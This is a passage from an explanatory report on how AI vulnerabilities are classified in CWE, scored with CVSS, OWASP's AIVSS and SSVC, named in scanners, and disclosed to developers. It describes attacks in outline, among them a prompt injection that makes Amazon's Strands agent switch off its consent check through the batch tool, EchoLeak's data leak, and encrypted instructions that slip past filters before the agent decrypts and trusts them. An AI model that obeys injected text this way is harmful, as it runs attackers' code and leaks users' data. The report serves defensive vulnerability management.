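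CWE-1427 suits this record well because the mistake was in how GitLab's software built the prompt. The software assembled the conversation for the model without neutralising special elements in it, presumably markers that separate one part of a conversation from another. GitLab could correct this in its own code, and customers could install the fix.

The second record, CVE-2026-78379, is less straightforward. It concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package of tools that developers can give to an AI agent. One tool runs Python code on the agent's machine and normally requires a person's consent first. Another, called batch, can call other tools and pass settings to them. An attacker could write a prompt that made the agent call the Python tool through batch with the consent requirement turned off, allowing the attacker's code to run without anyone's approval. Amazon fixed the flaw in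 version 0.8.5.

The consent check failed because the model could switch it off. A consent check is useful when the model has been misled, so the model should not control it. Amazon labelled this flaw CWE-1427 as well, and the attack does begin with a prompt, but an entry about authorization would help a developer avoid Amazon's mistake more than one about writing prompts.

### How often CNAs use the entries

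GCVE listed 19 CVE records under CWE-1427 in mid-October 2026, and CIRCL listed 32 in early December. Another three records used CWE-1426 by July, despite MITRE's advice, according to GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*. MITRE knew of no clear example of CWE-1434 when it published the entry in September 2025. It suspected that reports were describing the damage but overlooking the settings that caused it.

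CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 together account for 35 records, whereas Maugeri's system classed nearly 670 as attacks on AI between 2021 and 2025. The two counts cover different periods, and CWE-1427 did not exist for most of the period Maugeri's covers. Even so, the gap suggests that CNAs have filed most such flaws under older types or no type, so searching CVE by these two CWE numbers will miss most of them.

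Some of the 35 do not belong there either. In December 2026 IBM filed CVE-2026-124158 under CWE-1427, although it concerns an operating system that searches for a program library unsafely and has nothing to do with AI. The intended label was probably CWE-427, Uncontrolled Search Path Element. Two of the three records under CWE-1426 come from Mattermost, a workplace chat program. In one, CVE-2025-55074, an AI plugin let users find out when others had read a channel. GCVE quotes the cause as a failure to enforce access permissions, an ordinary mistake that occurred in an AI feature.

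### What CWE 5.0 changed

MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026 with Schema 8.0, the format other programs use to read the list. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes two changes that matter for AI.

The first is a set of custom lifecycle phases. CWE entries describe the stage of development at which a weakness can arise, how to detect it and when to act against it, but the standard stages came from ordinary software and did not include model training. Entries can now include stages specific to AI. CWE-1427 lists training as a point where the weakness can enter, and CWE-1434 recommends careful testing of settings during fine-tuning. The conversion is incomplete, since CWE-1434 still lists model training under "Build and Compilation" in explaining how the weakness arises.

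The second is a new relationship called Overlaps. Until now, MITRE could make one entry the child of another or call them peers, but it could not record that two entries partly cover the same ground. MITRE expects to use Overlaps rarely. CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 look like good candidates, because a single attack often involves a malicious instruction going into the model and a harmful command coming out.

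Version 5.0 also adds 16 weaknesses, but none seems specific to AI. According to MITRE's list of changes, the AI-specific group still has the same four entries.

Schema 8.0 would break some existing tools. For example, it renames "Category" to "Grouping", so a program that searches for the old word will find nothing. MITRE released version 4.21 on the same day, with parallel content in the older 7.x format, to give companies time to update their software. The older format can include some of the new information only as notes or in a reduced form. A scanner that still uses it may not be able to sort weaknesses by AI stage, so developers will get the improvements only as tool makers convert to the new schema.

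### One flaw under three schemes

Other organisations classify AI flaws differently. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a Top 10 of risks for applications that use language models. AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities, has its own taxonomy. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes that taxonomy in a review of sources on AI threats. The Strands flaw shows how poorly the labels in these schemes correspond.

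The OWASP list offers at least three labels. Prompt injection, which heads the list, describes how the attacker got in. Insecure output handling fits because the toolkit acted on the model's request without checking it properly. Excessive agency, meaning that an AI system has more power than it needs, fits because the agent could run any code. All three are reasonable because the list ranks risks, and one incident can involve several. An entry's number is its rank, which can change between editions, so the numbers make poor permanent identifiers.

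AVID's taxonomy has no label for prompt injection. It divides risks into security, ethics and performance, and the nearest security labels are "Software Vulnerability" and "Over-permissive API". "Software Vulnerability" is accurate but vague. The two subcategories of "Over-permissive API" are information leaks and excessive queries, though its name suggests a better fit. "Adversarial Example" is another possibility, although it is listed under "Model Bypass" next to causes such as insufficient training data.

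AVID also classifies a risk by which of six stages it arises in. The stages come from a standard method for data-mining projects and run from understanding the business problem, through preparing data and developing a model, to deployment. Amazon's mistake was in a tool that developers attach to a finished model. No stage covers that work, though "deployment" is probably the closest.

AVID's taxonomy does better with flaws that CWE was not designed for. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an AVID report about a model that judges whether text is positive or negative. The model gave biased results for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]", depending on the country. AVID classifies this flaw under bias and group fairness, while CWE has no obvious entry for it.

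A simple table cannot convert labels between CWE, OWASP and AVID. CWE-1427 would correspond to one, two or three OWASP labels depending on the flaw, and to an AVID label too broad to convert back without losing the original meaning. Anyone combining records from all three schemes would have to read each record or keep the schemes' labels side by side.

### Whether developers can fix prompt injection

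CWE-1427 defines the weakness as a flaw in how a product builds its prompts, which is something developers can change. But its longer description adds that a model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious. If that is true, no way of building the prompt is entirely safe.

Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text. Developers can mark where the email begins and train the model not to follow instructions in it, but the model may still follow them.

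Experts disagree about how much the distinction between instructions and data matters for classification. Robust Intelligence argues that AI systems generally do not keep the two apart, which makes their weaknesses harder to identify and manage. MITRE thinks the AI community overstates the importance of the distinction. CWE describes insecure behaviour, and in MITRE's view it matters little whether the behaviour comes from code, configuration or training data. MITRE is right that a weakness need not be a faulty line of code. But developers use CWE to find out what to change, and they cannot learn that from a description such as "the model follows instructions".

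Amazon's CVE-2026-136267 shows that the choice of model can matter too. The flaw was in Kiro Web, a hosted service in which AI agents write software. An attacker could run commands in a customer's workspace if the agent repeated specially written content back to the user. According to CIRCL, the attack depended on the agent running certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Other models may have been better at ignoring malicious text, or may just have formatted their answers differently. In either case, Amazon could fix its own service without retraining the models.

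Prompt injection probably combines a property of current models with mistakes that developers can correct. Developers can make a model less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text, but they cannot yet rule it out. They can also control what the model is able to do when an injection succeeds. GitLab and Amazon repaired the software around the model, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak. Under CWE-1426, MITRE similarly advises running generative models without special privileges, because nobody can trust their output.

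CWE has a precedent for components that nobody can use safely. CWE-242, Use of Inherently Dangerous Function, covers functions such as C's "gets", which reads input without any limit on its length. The developer's mistake is using the function at all. The comparison with language models is imperfect because programmers can replace "gets" with a safer function, while no available model is immune to prompt injection. Developers can still avoid giving a model both untrusted text and the power to do serious damage.

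CNAs should therefore label the correctable mistake first and add CWE-1427 to show how the attacker reached it. A CVE record can list several weakness types, and some CNAs already combine them this way. The Kiro record also lists CWE-78, which covers commands passed to an operating system. The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an AI programming tool, adds CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. Under this approach, the Strands record would need a second label for its consent check.

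The approach does not work for a jailbreak that only changes a model's text output, because there may be no second mistake to name. In its guidance, MITRE warns that jailbreaks may not belong under CWE-1427 but does not suggest another entry.

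## Scoring severity and naming the affected product

To act on a CVE ID, security teams also need a severity score and a standard name for the affected product. EchoLeak, the prompt injection that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal documents, has a standard product name and two conflicting severity scores, but Copilot's customers can learn fairly little from the name or the scores.

### Two scores for EchoLeak

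CVSS 3.1 calculates its base score from eight answers, using constants that FIRST sets in the specification. Four of the answers describe how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

The easiest answers are worth 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which gives 3.89. Three more answers describe the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each is worth 0.56 if the damage is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. The formula combines them into an impact sub-score (ISS):

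ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The remaining answer, scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond what the vulnerable component's own access controls govern. It determines the rest of the calculation:

- **Scope unchanged:** Impact = 6.42 × ISS, and Score = Impact + Exploitability
- **Scope changed:** Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15, and Score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

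The score rounds up to one decimal place and cannot exceed 10. If there is no impact, the score is 0. FIRST's committee sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those groups. The formula's constants are therefore based on the committee's groupings rather than on measurements of damage.

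According to GCVE (2025), Microsoft rated EchoLeak as easiest to exploit on all four exploitability questions. It also rated the scope as changed and the damage as high for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability. The ISS is therefore 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657, and the impact is 4.72. Adding the exploitability of 3.89 and multiplying by 1.08 gives about 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3, a "critical" score.

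NVD scored the same flaw 7.5, only "high". It agreed with Microsoft on six answers but chose unchanged scope and no damage to integrity. Those answers give an ISS of 0.56, an impact of 3.60 and a score of 7.48 before rounding. Changing one answer at a time shows how much each contributes to the gap between the two scores.

| Scope | Damage to integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) |
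| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (NVD) |

Neither organisation explains its answers in the record. Microsoft may have reasoned that Copilot draws on email and file services with their own access controls, while NVD may have treated Copilot and those services as one system. FIRST's guidance does not settle the matter. It counts a database as part of an application if only that application uses it, but an employee's mailbox serves programs besides Copilot.

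Both organisations also scored the flaw as needing no user interaction, although Copilot leaked nothing until the employee asked it a related question. If they had marked user interaction as required, Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 and NVD's 6.5.

Scorers disagree about ordinary software too. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) compares NVD's answers with Microsoft's on a sample of 40 records and finds that 82.2 percent match. For HiddenLayer, an AI security company, the figure was 92.6 percent in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025). Scorers therefore do not necessarily disagree more about AI products, at least when the flaws are of a familiar kind.

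### What CVSS 4.0 changes

FIRST released version 4.0 of the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* in November 2023, but both of EchoLeak's scores use version 3.1. Version 4.0 drops the scope question and rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to "subsequent systems". With it, Microsoft and NVD could still have disagreed about the boundary between Copilot and the mailbox, but readers would have seen which system each thought was damaged.

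The new version also distinguishes passive from active user interaction. Opening a web page that displays malicious content is passive, while dismissing a security warning is active. An employee's innocent question to Copilot fits the passive category fairly well, so scorers would no longer have to either ignore the employee's role or treat the question as a deliberate risk.

Attack complexity now covers only the defences an attacker has to get around, such as Copilot's filter for prompt injections. A new question, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise naturally when the system runs. FIRST's example is a race condition, in which an attack works only if two events happen in the right order. The attacker may therefore have to try several times. The attack requirements question is the closest CVSS comes to describing an attack that works only some of the time against a language model.

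### What the scores leave out

The attack requirements question has only two answers, "none" and "present", so a prompt injection that works half the time can get the same score as one that works once in a thousand tries. Version 3.1 is no more precise. It defines low complexity as repeatable success, so a scorer might choose high complexity for an unreliable attack. That choice would have reduced Microsoft's score for EchoLeak from 9.3 to 7.5.

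An attack with a low success rate can also become likely to succeed if the attacker repeats it. If each try succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5 percent per try, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 tries and a 99 percent chance within 90.

Neither assumption is entirely realistic. If a filter recognises the attacker's wording, all 90 emails may fail for the same reason. But an attacker who studies the failures and rewrites the email may need far fewer than 90 tries. Scorers would need to know both the success rate and how the supplier measured it.

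CVSS is also hard to apply to agents, because the damage a flaw can do depends on the agent's permissions. A prompt injection rated with the values NVD chose for EchoLeak scores 7.5. The same flaw would score 5.3 if the agent could read only mildly sensitive documents, because the damage to confidentiality would be low, and 9.8 if the agent could read, alter and delete everything.

CVSS can reflect this through its environmental questions, which customers answer to adjust the score to their own systems. But suppliers and databases typically publish only the base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that customers make the adjustment. To adjust the score for an agent, they need an up-to-date list of its tools and permissions.

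The most serious gap is harm that does not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a jailbreak makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon but exposes or damages no data, all three impacts are rated "none" and the formula gives a score of 0. Stretching integrity to cover the answer would be a poor fit, because FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, and accurate instructions for a weapon would cause more harm than false ones.

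Version 4.0 adds human safety, but counts only predictable, major physical injury. The flaw must also affect the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system. These criteria could cover a model that misreads a road sign, but not one that unfairly rejects loan applicants. The supplier's answer about safety never changes the score; only a customer's environmental answer can.

Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, argue that CVSS needs new measures for AI, such as susceptibility to poisoned data, but they acknowledge that nobody has a consistent way to measure such properties across applications. They also propose rescoring flaws as models change.

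Their own example shows the difficulty. They rate the severity of a membership inference attack on machine-learning services from Google and Amazon at 9.0, citing the exposure of confidential data, medium exploitability and the broad range of affected applications, but they give no formula. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that harms only confidentiality has a maximum base score of 8.6, and that score does not include the range of affected applications.

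Scoring providers could add AI measures to CVSS rather than build a new system. According to Help Net Security's *CVSS 3.1*, version 3.1 introduced an Extensions Framework that lets them add their own measures. Scores from different providers would be comparable only if they added the same ones.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP has built a separate score, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), on top of CVSS. It presented a draft in November 2025, with version 1.0 expected in 2026, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). The latest version appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026) announced in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS covers only agents, so it does not help with an ordinary chatbot or image classifier.

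The idea is that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. An assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and rates the agent on ten factors, such as whether it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, how unpredictable it is and whether it can modify itself. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1. OWASP then uses the total to close part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

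Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (Factor total ÷ 10) × Threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + Uplift) × Mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or missing defences to 0.67 for strong, tested defences.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false material in a database that a company's public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal data. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the factors total 7.5. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06. OWASP assumes no effective defences, so the final score is 8.9, which moves the flaw from medium to high severity.

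The ratings are debatable. OWASP gives this agent full marks for self-modification because it retrieves the poisoned material, but OWASP's own rubric reserves full marks for agents that alter their tools or control flow, or that generate or run code. If that factor were rated zero, the score would be 8.4.

A greater weakness is that the score can reflect the agent more than the flaw. If an agent's factors total 7.5, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 gets 7.3. OWASP recognises the issue and advises that when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, the owner should restrict the agent before patching the flaw. The advice is sensible, but the owner could reach the same conclusion from the ten ratings without combining them into one number.

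AIVSS scores also bunch together at the top of the scale. The first six of OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 8.9 to 10. OWASP tells users to ignore differences within a severity band, which leaves five of the six tied as critical. A company with many agents would learn little about which to deal with first.

Strong defences can bring an AIVSS score below the CVSS score it builds on, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. The mitigation factor, which is 0.67 for strong defences, applies to the whole total. In OWASP's example of a tool-using agent that an attacker turns against internal systems, strong defences would reduce the AIVSS score from 9.9 to 6.6, below the CVSS score of 9.4. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor provisional and plans to revise it using evidence from real deployments.

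AIVSS does not solve the problem of success rates either, because its formula has no input for how often an attack works. It raises the score for unpredictable behaviour, which makes sense for accidents, but the same unpredictability can make an attack less reliable.

Most evidence of AIVSS adoption comes from OWASP and its partners. OWASP (2025) promised to map its Top 10 for agents to AIVSS, and the project has published a guide linking the score to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, counts AIVSS among the new frameworks meant to fill the gap left by CVE-based methods. EchoLeak's record has no AIVSS score, and adding one would require first scoring the flaw under CVSS 4.0.

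### A decision in place of a number

CERT/CC developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a short decision tree instead of arithmetic. An organisation answers the tree's questions to arrive at an action. In CISA's version, the actions range from keeping track of a flaw to fixing it as soon as possible.

CISA uses CVE records to publish its answers to three of the SSVC questions. For EchoLeak, it found no exploitation, judged that attackers could automate the attack and rated the technical impact as total. It had initially rated the impact as partial, according to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), so scorers can revise their ratings under SSVC too. Each organisation then considers how much it depends on the system and how the flaw could affect the public.

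These questions suit AI somewhat better than CVSS does. Attackers can automate an attack that works only once in 20 tries, so a low success rate does not make it look harmless. A company also knows what its own agent can do, whereas the supplier has to guess. CISA's question about the public covers financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury.

The disadvantage is that a supplier cannot publish one decision for all its customers. Contracts and policies that require a fix above a certain score would also need rewriting. OWASP is working on an SSVC method for agents, which it wants people to use alongside AIVSS, and *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* describes a tool that already combines them. For a company deciding what to do about its own agent, SSVC seems the better starting point, though the AIVSS factors would still be a useful checklist of powers to restrict.

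### Naming a product that keeps changing

An organisation can use a severity score only if it can tell whether it has the affected product. Most scanners look for a Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) name, which lists the product's type, supplier, name and version. NVD's name for Copilot in the EchoLeak record begins "cpe:2.3:a:microsoft:365_copilot:-". The "a" stands for application, and the hyphen in place of a version number means that versions do not apply.

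Microsoft fixed a flaw in Copilot in May 2025, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), but published its CVE ID only in June. A scanner that relied on the product name alone could therefore warn every Copilot customer about a flaw Microsoft had already fixed. Checking the record's hosted-service tag could prevent this.

Other automated tools may rely on no better information. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which FIRST also runs, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. In November 2026, 18 months after the repair, GCVE showed an estimate of 7.2 percent for EchoLeak, higher than the estimates for about 94 percent of vulnerabilities.

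Package URLs instead name software by where people download it. For example, "pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1" is version 2.5.1 of PyTorch from the main library of Python packages. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat explained that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to match a flaw in a component to the products that contain it. Olandt recommended putting package URLs in software bills of materials, which are lists of a product's components.

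Package URLs can also name downloadable models. The format has a type for Hugging Face, a public library of models, and can specify an exact revision of a model's files. A record for a backdoored weight file could therefore be as precise as one for a faulty version of PyTorch. Customers of a hosted model have no file to identify, and the model can change without notice.

Fazelnia and colleagues had to make up names for the affected services in their example record. The names, "2024/google/cloud/ModelV01" and "2024/AWS/ModelV01", do not follow the CPE format and would not match anything in a scanner. The services also trained models on customers' own data, so even a correct service name would not identify the models at risk.

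Dates would be more practical. A supplier could state that a hosted assistant was vulnerable until a given date, and customers could check whether they had used it before then. They would have nothing to install, but they might want to search their logs for signs of data theft. Suppliers that offer dated snapshots of a model could also name the affected snapshots, although the software around a snapshot can still change.

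### Finding the descendants of a flawed model

A precise name covers only one set of weights. Developers fine-tune popular models, merge them and compress them to run on smaller machines, and each change produces a different file. A scanner checking for the digital fingerprint of a backdoored file would miss these modified versions, even when the backdoor still works.

Finding them requires a record of where each model came from. Fazelnia and colleagues propose an AI bill of materials, which extends a software bill of materials to models and data. It lists a model's version, creator, architecture and software dependencies, along with any foundation model it builds on. It also records where the training data came from, how people collected and labelled that data, and any checks on its quality.

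Such a list would help security teams find the systems that contain a given model, which Spring and colleagues identified as a difficulty. If someone discovered that a public dataset was poisoned, a company could search its bills of materials for models trained on that data. It would then need to test those models, since a small amount of poisoned data may have no effect.

The search works only if everyone uses the same names. The example from Fazelnia and colleagues lists the data source as "NIST (MNIST)", a well-known collection of handwritten digits, but gives no version or fingerprint. A program might not connect that entry to a warning about one altered copy, even though a person would recognise the name. The example also lists Facebook as the creator of models that run on Google's and Amazon's services, so a warning could go to the wrong company.

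The proposal also includes ethical and environmental information. That may be useful to buyers, but it gives developers more to fill in and does not help find a flawed component. A shorter list with exact identifiers for the parent model and datasets would probably be more useful for security, and developers would be more likely to keep it up to date. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, already have fields for models and datasets, so the list may not need a new format.

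Many developers will not want to reveal their training data, whatever the format. Some may not know everything their model was trained on, particularly if they started from another company's model. A bill of materials can trace a poisoned dataset only as far back as the first developer who left it out.

### What counts as fixed

CVSS 3.1 has an optional question about whether a fix is available. For EchoLeak, Microsoft gave the strongest answer, "official fix", which reduces the score by only 5 percent. Version 4.0 drops the question.

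A repair to ordinary software, like Microsoft's, is fairly easy to verify, and so is removing an agent's ability to send email. Retraining a model to resist an attack is harder to verify because the attack may still work occasionally.

Suppose retraining reduces an attack's success rate from 5 percent to 1 percent. Under the same assumptions as before, an attacker would need 459 tries instead of 90 for a 99 percent chance of success. The retraining helps considerably if the service blocks people after a few suspicious requests, but much less if the attacker can email every employee of a large company.

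A test in which every attack fails does not prove the flaw is gone. If the true success rate were 1 percent, 300 independent tries would all fail about one time in 20. The test also covers only the wordings the developer tried, and the next round of training could bring the flaw back.

The record format that Fazelnia and colleagues propose includes a status field with values such as "unresolved" and "patched". For a learned behaviour, it would be more honest to report which attacks the developer tested, how many tries it made, how often they worked, and the date and snapshot of the model. Customers could then decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. A company might accept a 1 percent attack success rate for an assistant that summarises public news, but switch off an assistant with the same rate if it can make payments.

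## Reporting a flaw that several AI systems share

A developer can retrain a model or restrict an agent to fix a flaw only after someone has found the flaw and reported it. Lachlan Davidson, who found the React bug, only had to report it to Meta. But a flaw in an AI system may affect several companies, because many products run on the same model or because an attack on one company's model also works on its competitors' models. The finder then has to report it to several companies, each with its own forms, conditions and definition of a flaw.

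Adversa AI, a security company, found such a flaw in 2026. An attacker could encrypt instructions so that the filters protecting an AI agent received only scrambled text, then get the agent to decrypt the instructions and trust them. This let the attacker collect the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and every prompt in the conversation. The technique worked on an agent from xAI (now called SpaceXAI) and on one mode of Google's Gemini.

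According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on disclosure policy, Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June and received an acknowledgement with no details or timetable. Adversa wrote twice more in August, got no reply and published its findings on 20 August, 11 weeks after the first report. By then the technique worked much less often on Gemini, though it is unclear whether Google had deliberately fixed the flaw.

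### Choosing whom to tell first

The developers of the affected models are the obvious people to tell, because only they can change a hosted model. But many of them have no suitable channel for jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

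Google instead relies on feedback tools in its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A "thumbs-down" on an answer brought no acknowledgement, and Google warns on its legal complaints form that it may take no action. Both tools are for complaints about a single answer, so neither has a place to describe a method that produces many harmful ones. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many kinds of harmful request. The report included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon but received only an automated response.

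The article suggests that developers may ignore such reports because they fear being sued, since a record that a company knew about a danger could help someone prove negligence. That is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence, which could also result from having too few staff to answer reports.

A report also has to reach the right team within a company. Adversa argued that developers should stop its attack in the software around the model. *Policy Pulse* points out that a company that sends every report labelled "AI vulnerability" to its model safety staff would send a report of this attack to people who may not control that software.

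The order in which the finder contacts companies matters because of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). OpenAI and Anthropic both require one for their bounty programmes on jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether someone who has signed may tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its models. A researcher who finds a shared flaw should therefore work out who else needs to know before signing anything, even if that means giving up a reward.

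Anthropic has a less restrictive programme for jailbreaks that make its Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing an NDA and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic set it up after the US government shut down access to the model over an alleged jailbreak, which suggests that outside pressure can change a programme's terms.

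Telling developers one at a time is also risky because if the first one repairs its model and announces the flaw, attackers can try the same method on the other developers' models. It is safer to tell them all on the same day and give them the same publication date, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

Some flaws have no owner to report them to, as CERT/CC found with classifiers trained by gradient descent. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, has a similar problem with design flaws in its specifications, because a specification has no supplier or patch. In August 2026 a W3C group drafted a process for reporting these flaws. Under the draft, how the consortium handles a flaw would depend on how mature the specification is. Nobody maintains gradient descent the way the W3C maintains its standards, so someone who finds a flaw in a common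 training method can only warn the developers who use it.

### What evidence developers need

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* shows what a coordinator expects in a report about ordinary software. The finder gives the product's name, the version tested, a technical description, the conditions an attack requires and any tools used. CERT/CC also asks for a proof of concept if possible, and accepts one file of up to 10 megabytes. Finders may use a pseudonym.

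A report of a flaw in an AI model often needs more than the model's name and version. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that they also need to know how the finder reached the model, since the same model may run on a website, through a programming interface and inside another company's product. They need to know about any special mode in use, such as extended reasoning, and the finder's location, which determines which laws apply. Some developers wanted a session identifier so they could find the conversation in their logs. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

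The finder also has to show that the behaviour is more than an occasional mistake. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses the example of a spam filter. Everybody expects it to miss some messages, so even a report of thousands of missed emails may only lead the supplier to add them to its training data. A simple method for getting any message past the filter is much more useful. For a shared flaw, the finder should record how many times they tried the method on each model and how often it worked, since a method that nearly always works on one model may rarely work on another.

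A proof of concept, such as the full text of a jailbreak, lets a developer confirm the flaw and test a repair. But a working jailbreak for weapons instructions is dangerous, and the risk grows with each organisation that receives it. It makes sense to send the full prompts only to those who can fix the model, and to give everyone else a description of the method and its success rate.

### What a coordinator can do

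A finder who cannot identify or reach every affected company can ask a coordinator to do it. CERT/CC has done this for software since 1988. Its online platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), lets finders and suppliers discuss a case privately before anyone publishes it. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, VINCE accepts anonymous reports, but anonymity limits how much the finder can participate in the discussion.

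In November 2023, CERT/CC's parent, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, added an AI Security Incident Response Team to respond to AI security incidents and lead research on reducing AI vulnerabilities. Its technical lead, Lauren McIlvenny, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people often report an AI flaw to a single supplier without checking whether other products share it. CERT/CC and the AI team can make that check, contact the companies involved, assign CVE IDs and publish a note for suppliers and users they could not reach individually.

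In 2024, CERT/CC published its lessons from coordinating AI cases. Longpre and colleagues cite these lessons as evidence that coordinators have begun to handle AI flaws through their normal process, but that reporting remains fragmented and inconsistent. Besides the hidden versions of hosted models, Longpre and colleagues describe two obstacles to using the software vulnerability process for AI. It can be hard to tell whether someone has exploited a model or the model has made an ordinary mistake. And once the developer has changed the model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw.

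A coordinator can give a report more weight, and its published note can warn customers when a company stays silent, but it can't force the company to answer or fix anything. CERT/CC says it has learned from nearly three decades of coordination that many disputes over disclosure have no single right answer.

### When the developer says the model works as designed

A developer may understand a report and still reply that the model is working as intended. Cattell and colleagues say that when a developer rejects a report of an ordinary software bug in this way, the finder can do little except publish the bug and argue. They consider this inadequate for machine learning, where a company may dismiss a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody else can check, and a finder may select examples that make a sound model look biased.

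Their alternative, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, defines a flaw as surprising behaviour that does not fit the model's stated purpose (its intent) and limits (its scope). The developer publishes both in a document called a model card. For example, the developer of a malware detector might state in its card that it misses no more than one malicious file in ten. Finding twenty missed files would not prove this claim false, because the claim allows for some misses. The finder would have to measure the miss rate on a fair sample.

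The finder submits example inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced and an explanation of how those outputs contradict the card. The developer checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card. It can ask for more data or reject the report as unsupported, out of scope or consistent with the model's intended behaviour.

If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent adjudication panel. The panel can ask the developer for data to support its rejection, and can examine confidential data without showing it to the finder. If the panel sides with the finder, it officially recognises the flaw, and the developer is then supposed to start addressing it. Cattell and colleagues also want software to check the examples automatically and keep rerunning them, because a later version of the model could bring the flaw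 back.

The scheme's weakness is that the developer writes the card. A company can put prompt injection out of scope by stating that its language model has no protection against it. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which would bring a use into scope once enough customers relied on it, whatever the original card said, but they do not set the threshold.

Flaws shared by several systems are harder to handle because the panel judges each report against one model's card. The same jailbreak could count as a flaw in a chatbot whose developer promises safe answers, but as an accepted limitation of a bare model meant for other developers to build on. That may be fair to both companies, but the finder would have to argue the case separately for each, and the panel could reach a different decision each time.

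AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* describes its process as mostly untested when proposed. AI Village tried parts of it at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received detailed model cards, submitted statistically supported reports and could take disputes to an independent panel. They regard this as proof that the method is feasible. The trial showed that a panel can work at an organised event, but competing companies would still have to agree to accept a panel's decisions in their ordinary business.

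### From the 2025 proposals to a shared form

A 2024 workshop on independent testing of AI led to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the workshop called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI developers and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws. Bugcrowd, whose representative was a co-author, particularly emphasises legal protection for researchers. Cohen and Sherrets describe HackerOne's participation in the workshop in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Both companies sell bug bounty services and would gain from more disclosure programmes, though the proposals do not depend on using either company.

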